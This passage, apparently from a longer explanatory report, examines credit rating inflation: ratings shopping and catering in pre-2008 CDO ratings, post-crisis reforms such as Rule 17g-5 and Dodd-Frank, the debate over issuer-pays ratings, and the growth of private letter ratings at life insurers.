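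The surveillance team was stricter. Its estimates of default correlation were 14.9 per cent higher on average. It judged the quality of the pool at least one notch worse for 36.8 per cent of the CDOs and at least one notch better for only 9.9 per cent. The scenario default rate, which had averaged 32.5 per cent, rose by 1.6 percentage points, more than twice the margin by which the notes in the earlier example passed.

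The gap between the two reports also appeared for CDOs that had already bought nearly all their assets and for those issued before 2007, so worse asset purchases than planned or a deteriorating mortgage market are unlikely to fully explain it. The surveillance team's higher correlations also predicted which AAA tranches the agency would later downgrade. Griffin and Tang note that surveillance analysts were generally thought to have lower pay and fewer colleagues, so their accuracy more likely came from not having to win the next deal than from better resources.

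For 19.7 per cent of the CDOs, at least one AAA tranche would have failed the agency's test under the surveillance team's numbers. The agency had this better information within months of the sale, but it had not downgraded any of these tranches by the time of the surveillance report.

### The better of two honest opinions

All of this suggests that the agency relaxed its standards. But ratings shopping can inflate published grades even when every agency is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, an issuer can privately obtain a rating from each of two agencies. Both ratings are correct on average but contain random errors. The issuer then chooses which to publish and sells the asset at auction.

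The price at the auction is

(E − aVS) / R,

where E is the payoff investors expect, V is their uncertainty about it (the variance), S is the quantity for sale, a measures how much investors dislike risk, and R is the return on a safe investment. Publishing a second rating reduces V, which raises the price. But if the second rating is lower than the first, it also reduces E. The issuer hides the lower rating when the loss from a smaller E outweighs the gain from a smaller V.

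Suppose the issuer always publishes only the higher rating. Each agency's error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ notches, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is ρ. This ρ describes mistakes by the agencies, not defaults in the pool. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of the two errors is zero in the long run, so all of the bias comes from the distance. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half of that distance is

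bias = σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

| Correlation between the agencies' errors | Bias when σ = 0.2 notch | Bias when σ = 2 notches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 notch | 1.13 notches |
| 0.5 | 0.08 notch | 0.80 notch |
| 0.9 | 0.04 notch | 0.36 notch |

An ordinary corporate bond might belong in the first column and a complicated CDO in the second. With independent errors, the bias is ten times as large for the CDO, although neither agency is less honest. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why issuer-pays ratings could work tolerably for thirty years and then fail when the mix of securities changed. Banks sold under $10 billion of CDOs built from structured securities in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006.

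The second and third rows of the table need careful interpretation because when agencies make the same mistakes, an issuer gains less by choosing between them, but the mistakes remain. If both agencies underestimate the chance of a national fall in house prices, both grades are too high, and the formula does not measure any of that error.

The model also assumes that investors don't notice the selection. An investor who knew that a bank had approached two agencies and published only one grade would assume that the other grade was lower. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors had learned from simpler securities, where shopping made little difference, and needed years of results from the new ones to discover the bias. This is plausible for a market that grew so quickly, though many CDO buyers were professional institutions that could have asked how many agencies the bank had approached.

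In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, complexity increases ratings shopping only up to a point. Ratings of extremely complex assets contain so little information that investors ignore them and issuers stop buying them. Below that point, an issuer may deliberately make an asset more complex, because the more the raters disagree, the higher the best rating is likely to be. When investors pay for the ratings instead, they have no reason to suppress low ones. But free-riding among investors can then make the market for ratings collapse, and Skreta and Veldkamp think that biased ratings could be better than none.

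### Matching the more lenient rival

Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs with AAA notes worth $1.80 trillion. Moody's and S&P had both rated 84.7 per cent of these notes by value. Where both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed for 96.3 per cent of the value. This suggests that banks did not simply publish the best grade and hide the rest, which should have left many CDOs with a rating from only one large agency.

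Investors found this agreement reassuring. They asked for a yield about 4 to 5 basis points higher on CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies. On a typical deal, saving even 4 basis points was worth about $1.5 million to the bank, three times the $500,000 cost of a second rating.

CDOs rated AAA by two agencies did worse than those with only one AAA rating. The odds of an event of default were about 63 per cent lower for CDOs with one rating, after allowing for asset type, year of issue and the yield that investors had demanded. An event of default is a formal notice that the CDO has broken one of the conditions in its prospectus, such as paying interest on time, so this result does not depend on the agencies' later grades. Under pure shopping, with honest and independent agencies, the CDOs with two AAA ratings should have been safer, as investors believed.

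Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the reverse, that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. But their data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed ratings until June 2010. Their result also held for CDOs of asset-backed securities alone, the type that Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied. Their comparison is still limited, because only 11.1 per cent of the CDOs had a single rating, and banks may have chosen one agency for unusual deals.

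Griffin and colleagues therefore turned to 716 CDOs that both agencies had rated and for which both sets of assumptions were available. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30.3 per cent on average, and their default correlations by 57.2 per cent. When the economists ran both sets of assumptions through the same model, the share of a CDO that qualified for AAA differed by an average of six percentage points. Moody's assumptions were more lenient for 63 per cent of the deals. Even so, the agencies usually gave AAA to exactly the same notes.

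The two agencies reached this agreement by granting larger AAA shares than their models supported. When S&P's model supported an AAA share ten percentage points smaller than Moody's model did, S&P added about seven points to its model's result. In the reverse case, Moody's added about 3.5 points. These estimates control for the risk of the deal.

Some of this relationship follows from how the economists measured it. Suppose S&P's model supports a AAA tranche of 70 per cent and Moody's supports one of 80 per cent, and both agencies give AAA to an 80 per cent tranche. S&P's adjustment is then ten points and Moody's is zero, whatever S&P's reason for agreeing. The bank got two AAA grades on the 80 per cent tranche, but if both agencies had kept to their models, it would have had to choose between one AAA grade on that tranche and two on a 70 per cent tranche.

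S&P might have had good reasons for agreeing, such as information that neither model included. Its adjustments also tracked Moody's model when S&P's own model was more generous, which competitive pressure alone would not explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks usually designed their deals around Moody's model, and find that actual AAA shares were closer to its results.

The later downgrades are more informative about motive. A one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment was associated with 93 per cent higher odds of a downgrade. For Moody's, the odds were 32 to 42 per cent higher. When the crisis forced the agencies to lower their grades, S&P cut further than Moody's on the CDOs that it had originally considered riskier. The agencies' original disagreement had been about real risk, and it reappeared once they were no longer competing for deals.

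This is the best evidence that agencies catered to banks, though catering still depended on shopping, because an agency relaxes its standard to keep a bank from going elsewhere. If the threat of leaving works, very few banks need to leave, which would explain why so many deals had two matching ratings even though agencies were under pressure from shopping.

Griffin's review adds evidence from the agencies' legal settlements with the US Justice Department and several states. S&P paid $1.375 billion and Moody's $864 million. In an agreed statement of facts, S&P admitted delaying a stricter CDO model because it was concerned about losing business. Moody's staff had developed a method that took more account of correlation between mortgage securities, and one analyst warned that it would make AAA harder to achieve. Griffin consulted for the governments on both cases and co-wrote all three studies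 described here that used data from the agencies' own CDO models, so confirmation of their results by economists without that connection would be valuable. The settlement documents do not depend on the studies' statistics.

### When reputation is not enough

An agency that sells inflated grades risks its reputation, and without a reputation it has little to sell. Whether this restrains it depends on the sums involved. Let F be the profit from the business that a lenient grade wins, q the chance that investors discover the leniency, and L the future profit the agency would then lose. Leniency pays if

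F > qL.

Suppose an inflated rating has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered. Ignoring costs, inflating a rating to win a single $500,000 fee is unprofitable if the agency would lose more than $10 million when caught. But a small number of banks arranged most CDOs, and each came back repeatedly. If refusing one deal would also lose the agency the next nine, the fees at stake, F, rise to $5 million, and inflating the rating is unprofitable only if the agency would lose more than $100 million when caught.

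Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) showed in a formal model that concern for reputation does not always keep an agency honest. Reputation keeps it honest when enough of its income comes from rating simpler products, since a scandal would put that income at risk. As complicated products bring in a larger share of its income, the agency has more to gain from inflating their ratings while investors still trust it. This describes the agencies in 2006 better than in 1976.

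Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) added competition and investors who take ratings at face value. As Griffin and colleagues explain, competition in this model makes it easier for agencies to cater to issuers, and ratings are less inflated in a downturn, when agencies worry more about their reputations. In a boom, few borrowers default and an inflated rating can go unnoticed for years, so q is small. House prices rose for most of the CDO boom, and a homeowner in difficulty could usually refinance or sell.

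Regulation can also reduce L. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, quotes a 1995 speech to the SEC by McGuire, the head of Moody's rating practice. McGuire warned that once regulators relied on ratings, issuers were paying for "a license from a government", which an agency could keep selling even after investors had stopped believing its grades.

Concern for reputation works best at keeping ratings accurate when customers reward accuracy. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told the company's board in October 2007 that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", because banks gave the work to whichever agency required the least protection against losses on the AAA notes. He warned that unchecked competition like this could put the whole financial system at risk. An agency that kept its standards would have protected its reputation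 for accuracy, but the banks paying for ratings did not value that reputation.

### Grades that stayed high after new business stopped

If fees caused inflated ratings, ratings should have become more accurate once there were no more fees to win. Lucas, a former Moody's and UBS analyst, argues that the collapse of the subprime mortgage market tested this, and that S&P's ratings did not become more accurate. Subprime mortgages are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. Banks sold $509 billion of bonds backed by them in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none in 2008. Sales of CDOs built from those bonds fell from $182 billion in 2006 to under $1 billion in the second half of 2007. S&P therefore had almost no new subprime business to lose by downgrading the old securities, and it badly needed accurate ratings for the sake of its reputation.

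From July 2007 to June 2009, S&P was slow to lower its ratings on subprime bonds. In April 2008, analysts at UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a widely followed set of market indices would lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of these as investment grade, including 24 as AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and all of them did. At the time of the prediction, S&P rated 39 of them as investment grade and only 36 as CC, the grade that Lucas considers right for a bond certain to default.

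Lucas worked at UBS when it made these forecasts and then returned to Moody's, S&P's main rival, so the choice of UBS as the benchmark and S&P as the target is not neutral. But the other evidence supports the same conclusion. JP Morgan's analysts had also been predicting widespread defaults since February 2007, and by April 2008 insuring the lowest investment-grade subprime bonds cost 85 to 94 per cent of their face value. Lucas also found that Fitch's ratings were the most accurate among the three large agencies, though still too high.

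Lucas thinks it unlikely that S&P was protecting other business that banks angry about subprime downgrades could have taken elsewhere. Many investors in corporate bonds insisted on an S&P rating, and the finance directors who bought those ratings did not care how S&P treated mortgages. The banks had also given up on subprime. UBS had recognised $37.4 billion of losses by April 2008, and banks that wanted to defend the old grades would hardly have let their own analysts publish such grim forecasts.

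Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts no longer knew how to judge credit, because for decades the agency had earned its money without needing to be good at it. This explains the slow downgrades well, but it explains what happened before 2007 less well. S&P's surveillance team had produced better estimates than its ratings team, and S&P had a stricter CDO model that it chose not to release on schedule. At least some of its staff could recognise the risk, but the agency failed to act on what they found.

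Incompetence also does not predict the pattern of the errors. Analysts who are bad at their job have no reason to be more generous when a rival's model is more lenient. Griffin's review cites further studies in which agencies gave better ratings to the largest issuers of mortgage securities and to the banks that brought them the most rating business. Ordinary error does not easily explain why better customers got higher ratings, though it could explain why all the ratings were too high.

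Inertia probably explains much of what Lucas observed. Most of the 2008 ratings were old ones that S&P had issued when there were fees to win and had not changed since. S&P had also kept AAA ratings unchanged earlier, when its own surveillance numbers no longer supported them. Even after it began testing new CDOs against the correct AAA default rate in April 2007, it kept monitoring older ones with the looser rate. By downgrading quickly, S&P would also have admitted that its original rating was wrong, at a time when investors were looking for someone to sue. Lucas considers whether S&P feared losing business but not whether it feared this admission.

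The episode is therefore strong evidence that removing fees does not quickly reverse the inflation, but only weak evidence that fees did not cause it. An evaluator rewarded for leniency for years may have stopped collecting the information, hiring the people and keeping the habits that accuracy requires. Lucas blames the issuer-pays model for the loss of skill at S&P, and objects only to the idea that banning it would be enough. Lucas would instead require agencies to earn at least as much from selling research to investors as from issuers. Issuers' fees now bring in about twenty times as much as research sales, so an agency could keep its existing rating business only by producing research that investors wanted to buy.

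## The reforms after 2008 and what they changed

Issuers still choose and pay most of the agencies that rate them. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 and the European Union's 2013 regulation left that arrangement in place and instead targeted specific ways an issuer's choice of agency can distort a rating.

| What the measure attacks | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | SEC Rule 17g-5 gives deal data to agencies that the bank did not hire | In force, but agencies rarely use it to publish ratings |
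| Catering | SEC rules of 2014 keep sales staff and sales motives out of analysis | In force, with continuing breaches |
| Carelessness | Dodd-Frank makes agencies liable as experts for ratings in prospectuses | Almost without effect since 2010 |
| Demand for high grades | Section 939A takes ratings out of federal regulations | Federal agencies mostly complied, but private rules still use ratings |
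| Long relationships | An EU rule makes some issuers change agency every four years | In force, but hardly any deals of that kind remain |
| The issuer's choice of agency | Section 939F proposes that a board assign agencies to deals | The SEC studied it in 2012 and did not adopt it |

### Data for agencies that the bank did not hire

A bank can shop for ratings partly because it controls who sees the deal. An agency that the bank rejected, or never approached, lacks the data to publish a second opinion. Since June 2010, Rule 17g-5 has required disclosures intended to give other agencies that data for structured products such as mortgage securities and CDOs. The hired agency must list each new deal on a password-protected website. When the bank gives that agency information, it must simultaneously post the same information on its own website, where other recognised agencies can read it. An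 agency that uses these sites regularly has to rate at least a tenth of the deals it looks at.

A bank that turned away a strict agency would then risk the agency publishing its strict grade anyway. But agencies have published very few ratings this way, probably because nobody pays for them. Egan-Jones could make S&P more careful, as Xia found, because subscribers paid for its coverage. Rule 17g-5 gives agencies data but no income, and an agency that criticises a bank's deal for free may lose the bank's next deal. An SEC official has since hinted that the regulator could reassess the rule, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5*.

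Agencies must also disclose more than they used to. Required disclosures include rating histories, performance statistics and, with each new grade, how sensitive that grade is to the agency's assumptions (SEC annual staff report, 2025). Investors can use these disclosures to compare agencies' records, if the information is accurate. SEC examiners found that some of one agency's forms gave the wrong grade and even the wrong borrower.

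None of these reforms reveals the preliminary ratings that a bank collected and discarded. In October 2009 the SEC proposed making issuers disclose preliminary ratings, the remedy for ratings shopping that Sangiorgi and Spatt's analysis supports, but it never adopted the proposal.

### Separating sales from analysis

Under the SEC's 2014 rules, an agency may not issue a rating if anyone who sells its services helped determine it, or if sales considerations influenced an analyst. When an analyst leaves to work for a company they recently rated, the agency must check whether the prospect of the job affected the rating. An older rule bars an agency from issuing ratings for a client that provided 10 per cent or more of its revenue in the previous year, although the SEC gave Kroll (KBRA), a smaller agency, a temporary exemption.

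SEC staff examine every recognised agency each year, but the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. An examiner can object if an agency departs from its own method, but not if the method itself is too generous.

Even the separation of staff has proved hard to enforce. In 2013, SEC examiners found that four smaller agencies had failed to separate their analytical and business divisions (Carrier Management, 2013). Ten years later, examiners found that a small agency assessed its analysts in a way that encouraged speed regardless of quality and appeared to serve sales goals. The agency dropped the system, but SEC staff still saw weaknesses in its controls. Among the large agencies, S&P paid $20 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that its commercial staff had pressed analysts to give a 2017 mortgage deal the grade the issuer had been led to expect.

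The settlements over pre-crisis ratings were meant to change behaviour as well as punish it. S&P settled with the Justice Department in February 2015 and Moody's in January 2017. Both acknowledged that they had not followed their own standards for structured products and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings.

Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested whether agencies kept that promise. The pre-crisis type of mortgage security had almost disappeared by then, so they used company loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. For example, the Walt Disney Company took out a $2.25 billion credit facility in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have left Disney's interest rate unchanged, while one from A to A- would have added one basis point, or up to $225,000 a year. An agency concerned only with credit risk should ignore this difference, but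 one that wants to please Disney has more reason to avoid the second downgrade than the first.

The sample contains 1,988 loans to 510 companies from 2000 to 2016. Agencies downgraded a borrower in 2.57 per cent of quarters on average. If a downgrade would have raised the borrower's interest rate by an extra 12 basis points (one standard deviation), the chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 of a percentage point, or about a quarter. Agencies were especially reluctant when their own grade determined the interest rate. The pattern did not appear in loans whose interest rate depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings. It held when Herpfer and Maturana looked only at changes within a single loan, so it does not arise only because safer companies choose riskier-looking contracts.

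The pattern did not weaken after S&P's settlement. It was roughly stable from 2001 to 2016, so the agencies do not seem to have reformed earlier for fear of being sued. But the data end in December 2016, less than two years after S&P settled and before Moody's did. Downgrades are rare, so a modest improvement over such a short period would be easy to miss.

The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged about 4 basis points more for each one-standard-deviation increase in how much the average downgrade would raise the interest rate. Investors who later bought such loans from the banks apparently did not demand the same compensation, though only 75 loans had the price data needed to check this.

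Baghai and Becker studied what S&P did after losing business (*Reputations and Credit Ratings*, 2020). In July 2011, S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a commercial mortgage deal worth about $1.5 billion because of doubts about how it had applied its method. The banks had to abandon the sale, and for a time issuers largely stopped hiring S&P for similar deals. S&P then became more lenient relative to other agencies and recovered part of the business. In January 2015, it paid $77 million to settle charges by the SEC and two states over its commercial mortgage ratings, and accepted a one-year ban from rating the main type of deal.

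S&P had lost the trust of issuers, who could restore its income much sooner than investors could. This differs from the case that defenders of the agencies often describe, in which an agency with a damaged reputation becomes stricter to win back investors' trust. One episode at one agency can't show how common S&P's response is, but agencies still face the same pressure. According to SEC staff, the agency DBRS rated 37 per cent by value of "conduit" deals, which pool many commercial mortgages, in 2022 and none in 2023. An agency can therefore lose its whole share of a market within a year, long before anyone knows whether its grades were accurate.

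### Liability for careless ratings

Investors who lose money because a prospectus was misleading can sue the experts whose opinions it quotes, such as auditors, without proving intent to deceive. An SEC rule used to exempt recognised rating agencies from this liability. Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption, and House Republicans later tried to restore it, according to GlobalCapital's *Republicans Move To Reinstate Credit-Rater Liability Exemption*.

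The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in prospectuses. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out, and investors could look it up elsewhere. But SEC rules required prospectuses for many asset-backed securities to state the rating, so without the agencies' consent nobody could sell these securities to the public. In July 2010, within days of the Act becoming law, SEC staff told Ford's lending business that they would not object if it left the ratings out. That November they extended the concession indefinitely. The liability is still in the statute, but it has little effect if prospectuses don't contain ratings.

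Other parts of the Act did increase agencies' legal risk. For example, investors suing for fraud now only have to allege that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind its rating. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, examined whether corporate bond ratings improved as a result. It found that agencies gave lower but no more accurate grades after the Act, and that downgrades became less informative. According to Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), the paper's data for 2006 to 2012 show that agencies rated bonds as junk 20 per cent more often after the Act and gave nearly twice as many false warnings. Stock and bond prices fell only about half as much after a downgrade as they had before the Act.

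Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an honest adviser worries about looking biased. If investors suspect agencies of favouring issuers, an agency can protect itself by giving a low grade whenever it is unsure. Suppose an agency used to downgrade ten companies a year, eight of which were in trouble. If it now downgrades 20, of which ten are in trouble, it catches two more, but the share of downgraded companies that are in trouble falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Investors would be right to react less to each downgrade.

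Dimitrov and colleagues found larger effects in industries where Fitch was weak, and where S&P and Moody's therefore had more reputation to protect. This fits Morris's model. But the false-warning figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any junk bond that doesn't default within a year, and most don't. The Act also applied to all the agencies at once, so there was no unaffected agency to compare them with, as there was with Moody's in 1974. The crisis had also given agencies good reason to be cautious, and comparing grades before and after 2010 can't entirely separate that from the effect of the law.

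Excessive strictness also does harm. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) compares low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. After the Act, the low-rated companies reduced their borrowing and investment, apparently because another downgrade would have been so expensive.

These lower grades are compatible with Herpfer and Maturana's evidence of continuing favouritism. An agency can become stricter with every client and still be less strict with those who have more to lose from a downgrade. Fear of lawsuits lowers the average grade but doesn't remove the incentive to treat valuable clients better.

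### Removing ratings from regulations

Section 939A addresses the value that regulations give to high grades. *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*, from the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation, explains that the section required every federal agency to review its regulations, remove requirements to rely on ratings and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. If a high grade no longer reduces a bank's capital requirement, a lenient rating agency's grades are worth less to issuers.

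There is some evidence that this worked. Many rules used the lower rating for a bond with two ratings and the middle rating for a bond with three. So if S&P rated a bond BBB- and Moody's gave it the equivalent of BB+, a BBB- from Fitch would make it investment grade. *The Game Changer* finds that after Dodd-Frank, companies near the investment-grade line became less likely to buy a third rating for a new bond. When S&P and Moody's put a bond on opposite sides of the line, the third rating also had a much weaker effect on the interest rate. Issuers had evidently been buying some of these ratings for their regulatory effect.

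Private rules have been slower to change. The newsletter Open Banker reports that many mutual funds and pension plans can buy only bonds rated by S&P or Moody's, and sometimes Fitch. Some bond indices also use only certain agencies' ratings, and S&P owns one such index family, iBoxx. Indices matter more as more money follows them. Index funds held 21 per cent of the assets in long-term US funds at the end of 2011 and 43 per cent ten years later, according to figures that SEC staff cite.

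The US government still finds ratings useful. The terms of the Federal Reserve's 2020 pandemic programme to buy corporate bonds referred to the major agencies' grades. Regulators can easily remove ratings from a regulation, but they then need another quick way to tell safe bonds from risky ones.

### Rotation in the European Union

European legislators worried that rating agencies, like company auditors, could grow too close to a client over many years. In 2011 the European Commission proposed requiring issuers in general to change agencies regularly. The 2013 regulation applied this requirement only to re-securitisations, which are securities built from other securities, such as a CDO of mortgage bonds. An issuer of these may use the same agency for at most four years and must then wait as long as the contract lasted, up to four years, before hiring it again.

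Rotation brings in a new agency with no earlier rating to defend. That might have helped in 2008, when S&P was slow to downgrade its own subprime ratings. But the issuer still chooses the replacement, so an agency hoping to be chosen can still gain by being lenient. Rotation also loses what the first agency has learned about the issuer.

There is no useful European evidence on how these effects balance, because the market for re-securitisations had collapsed by the time the rule took effect. In 2019 the EU banned most new re-securitisations. The 2013 regulation also requires issuers of structured products to obtain two ratings from different agencies. If agencies match each other's grades, as they did for American CDOs, a second rating adds little protection.

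### The proposal to assign agencies

Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. Under his amendment, which the Senate passed in May 2010, an issuer of a structured product would have applied for an initial rating to a new board, most of whose members would have represented investors. The board would have picked the agency at random or by a formula that could take past accuracy into account. The issuer would still have paid for the rating, but could not have expressed a preference. It could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice.

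Negotiators from the two houses of Congress turned the plan into section 939F, which ordered the SEC to study the plan first. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC was then supposed to introduce the system unless it found that an alternative would serve investors better. The section also directed the SEC to act as it considered "necessary or appropriate", which gave the agency room to do nothing.

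The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it compared an assignment system, a stronger version of Rule 17g-5 and other ways of paying agencies, and recommended a public discussion of all three. The staff wanted more research before making a decision, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 and has not adopted an assignment system since.

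*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020), a paper from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, sets out the main objections to assigning rating work to agencies. An agency that gets the same share of work however well it performs has little reason to invest in better analysis, so assigned ratings might be less biased but also less accurate. Someone would have to decide which agencies qualify, and defaults can only measure an agency's performance over a full credit cycle, which takes years. Agencies might set ratings too low so that they wouldn't have to downgrade them later. They might also hesitate to downgrade government debt if the government controlled the list of qualifying agencies.

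The objection about effort is strongest against a pure lottery. Franken's board could have sent more work to agencies with better records, which would have given them a reason to be accurate if the board could measure accuracy soon enough. The concern about government debt is weaker because the proposal covered only structured products, though an agency might still worry about angering whoever controlled its other work. Two schemes that did assign evaluators, one for factory audits in Gujarat and one for mortgage bonds held by US insurers, provide better evidence on these points than the SEC had in 2012.

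### The case for keeping issuer-pays

Most reforms left the payment model alone, and there are serious arguments for doing so. The simplest is that issuer-paid ratings can be free to everyone. Mandel notes that households directly hold less than 7 per cent of the $14 trillion of US corporate bonds. Most of the rest belongs to institutions such as mutual funds and insurers, which have their own reasons to make their holdings look safe. Public ratings help these institutions choose bonds and also let savers and regulators check the institutions, while a private subscription service would only help the institutions choose.

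Public ratings also expose agencies to criticism from academics, journalists and competitors. Mandel shows that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher grades in 2006 defaulted less often over the next ten years. This supports the order in which the agencies ranked the securities, but it doesn't show that the grades were set at the right level.

The issuer-pays model also allows wider coverage. Because investors can often free-ride on someone else's subscription, a subscriber-funded agency has to concentrate on bonds that interest many paying customers. Large institutions could pay the most, but they have their own analysts and need ratings least. According to SEC figures, Egan-Jones had 14,249 ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. S&P had 160,592, excluding its 895,230 ratings of government debt, most of which few investors would subscribe to read. This comparison somewhat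 overstates the advantage of issuer-pays, since S&P is also much older and better known. Egan-Jones also now earns money from private ratings, not just subscriptions.

Issuers may also be more willing to share private information with an agency they have hired. A change in disclosure law provides some evidence that this information is useful. Since 2000, Regulation FD has barred companies from giving important news to selected market professionals before the public. It originally exempted agencies that published their ratings, but Dodd-Frank removed the exemption. *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a study which found that companies then shared less bad news with agencies and that downgrades became less timely. This supports Bonsall's view that agencies use what companies tell them, though many other rules also changed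 in 2010, so the cause is hard to establish. The benefit also depends on the agency's access to information rather than on who pays it, so a regulator could let companies share information with an agency that somebody else pays.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, offer a newer argument, which is that issuer-paid ratings encourage managers to run their companies better. In their basic model, the company's final value is

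X = A + θ,

where A is the effort of an insider, such as a founder, and θ stands for everything about the company that the insider can't control. A rating agency receives a signal about each and decides how much weight to give them. It then sells the rating either to investors or to the company.

Investors want to predict X better than other traders do. They can already work out how much effort a rational founder will make, so they learn more from news about θ, and an agency that sells to investors puts all the weight on θ. The founder may have to sell shares before the company's value is known, and wants the rating to reflect effort so that working harder raises the price. But investors would ignore a rating based only on effort, because they already expect that effort. An agency that sells to the company therefore combines the two signals. Investors respond to the rating because it contains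 news about θ, and the founder is rewarded for effort.

In a version for credit ratings, the company has to refinance its debt, and a better rating gets it better terms. Issuer-paid ratings then give managers a reason to make the company safer, while investor-paid ratings do not. If this effect is large, forcing agencies to charge investors would make some borrowers riskier.

The model doesn't estimate the size of the benefit from issuer-paid ratings, and they aren't always the better choice in it. Investor-paid ratings do better when shares are easy to trade, because information is then more valuable to traders. In practice, the benefit of issuer-paid ratings also depends on the agency reporting a company's effort honestly, because a company that can get a higher grade by threatening to leave has less reason to earn one.

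As Mandel stresses, investors who pay have conflicts of their own, such as wanting the agency to delay downgrades of bonds they already hold. Across many subscribers, the pressures from buyers and holders partly offset each other, and a single subscriber usually matters less to an agency than a large bank whose deals it rates. But these conflicts are a good reason not to expect that changing who pays will be enough to make ratings accurate.

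### Rules and market shares in 2026

In the United States, Rule 17g-5, the 2014 separation rules and annual examinations remain in force. The expert-liability provision is still mostly dormant, and section 939F has produced no assignment system. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, supervises agencies under the 2013 rules. Britain copied those rules into its own law when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority has supervised agencies there since 2021. In all three jurisdictions, issuers can still choose and pay their agency.

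Since 2008, competition has grown most in structured products, where issuers have the most freedom to choose between opinions. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had 98.8 per cent of all outstanding US ratings in 2007 and still had 94.15 per cent at the end of 2023, when they also earned 91.9 per cent of the revenue. They hold roughly nine-tenths of the EU market by revenue and also dominate in Britain. But their share of US ratings on asset-backed securities was only 67 per cent at the end of 2023. *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Kroll rated more mortgage-backed securities than any other agency in 2025.

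The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) puts the number of recognised agencies at 11 in June 2026, one more than at the end of 2024. Egan-Jones applied to rate government debt and asset-backed securities again after losing permission more than a decade earlier. In March the SEC questioned whether it had the financial and managerial resources to rate them reliably, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC rejected the application on 12 August. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to be able to address the SEC's concerns.

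## Private letter ratings: inflation when the investor pays

Charging investors for ratings instead of issuers may not prevent inflated grades. Investors lose money if a bond defaults, but a US life insurer can also gain from a grade it privately thinks is too high, because a higher grade reduces the capital it must hold for as long as it owns the bond.

The capital charge on a bond is a percentage of the bond's value. Until the end of 2021, regulators sorted bonds into six broad categories with one charge each. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this encouraged insurers to buy the riskiest bonds in each category, which paid more interest for the same capital. A reform then replaced these categories with 20, so that each rating notch has its own charge.

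| Grade | Charge before the reform | Charge since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A- | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BBB | 1.26% | about 1.5% |
| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB- | 4.46% | 6.02% |

Rating a $100 million bond BBB instead of BB+, a difference of two notches, now frees about $1.65 million that the insurer can pay to its owners or use to support new business. Before the reform, raising a bond from A- to AAA saved an insurer nothing. It now saves $860,000 on every $100 million.

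### Ratings that few people see

A private letter rating uses the same scale as a public one and gets the same capital charge, but the agency doesn't publish it. In 2018 life insurers held $46 billion of bonds with private ratings, or 1.5 per cent of their bond portfolios. By 2025 they held $481 billion, or 12.2 per cent. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a May 2026 paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, as quoted in a reply that Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) wrote for the rating agency KBRA.

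Insurers linked to investment firms such as Apollo, Blackstone and KKR use private ratings heavily, in some cases on more than 20 per cent of their rated credit. But Massachusetts Mutual, a much more traditional company, has them on 24 per cent, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, which is reasonable when the borrower is a private company that publishes no accounts.

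Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS issue most of the private ratings that life insurers use. The industry's three largest agencies have mostly stayed out of the growth in private ratings. They rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000, according to an International Monetary Fund count cited by the magazine Institutional Investor.

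Egan-Jones's coverage for subscribers seemed to make S&P more careful. The customers for its private ratings have a different interest, and Gschossmann and colleagues cite 2024 research by Bonsall and others that found the agency's grades biased towards optimism.

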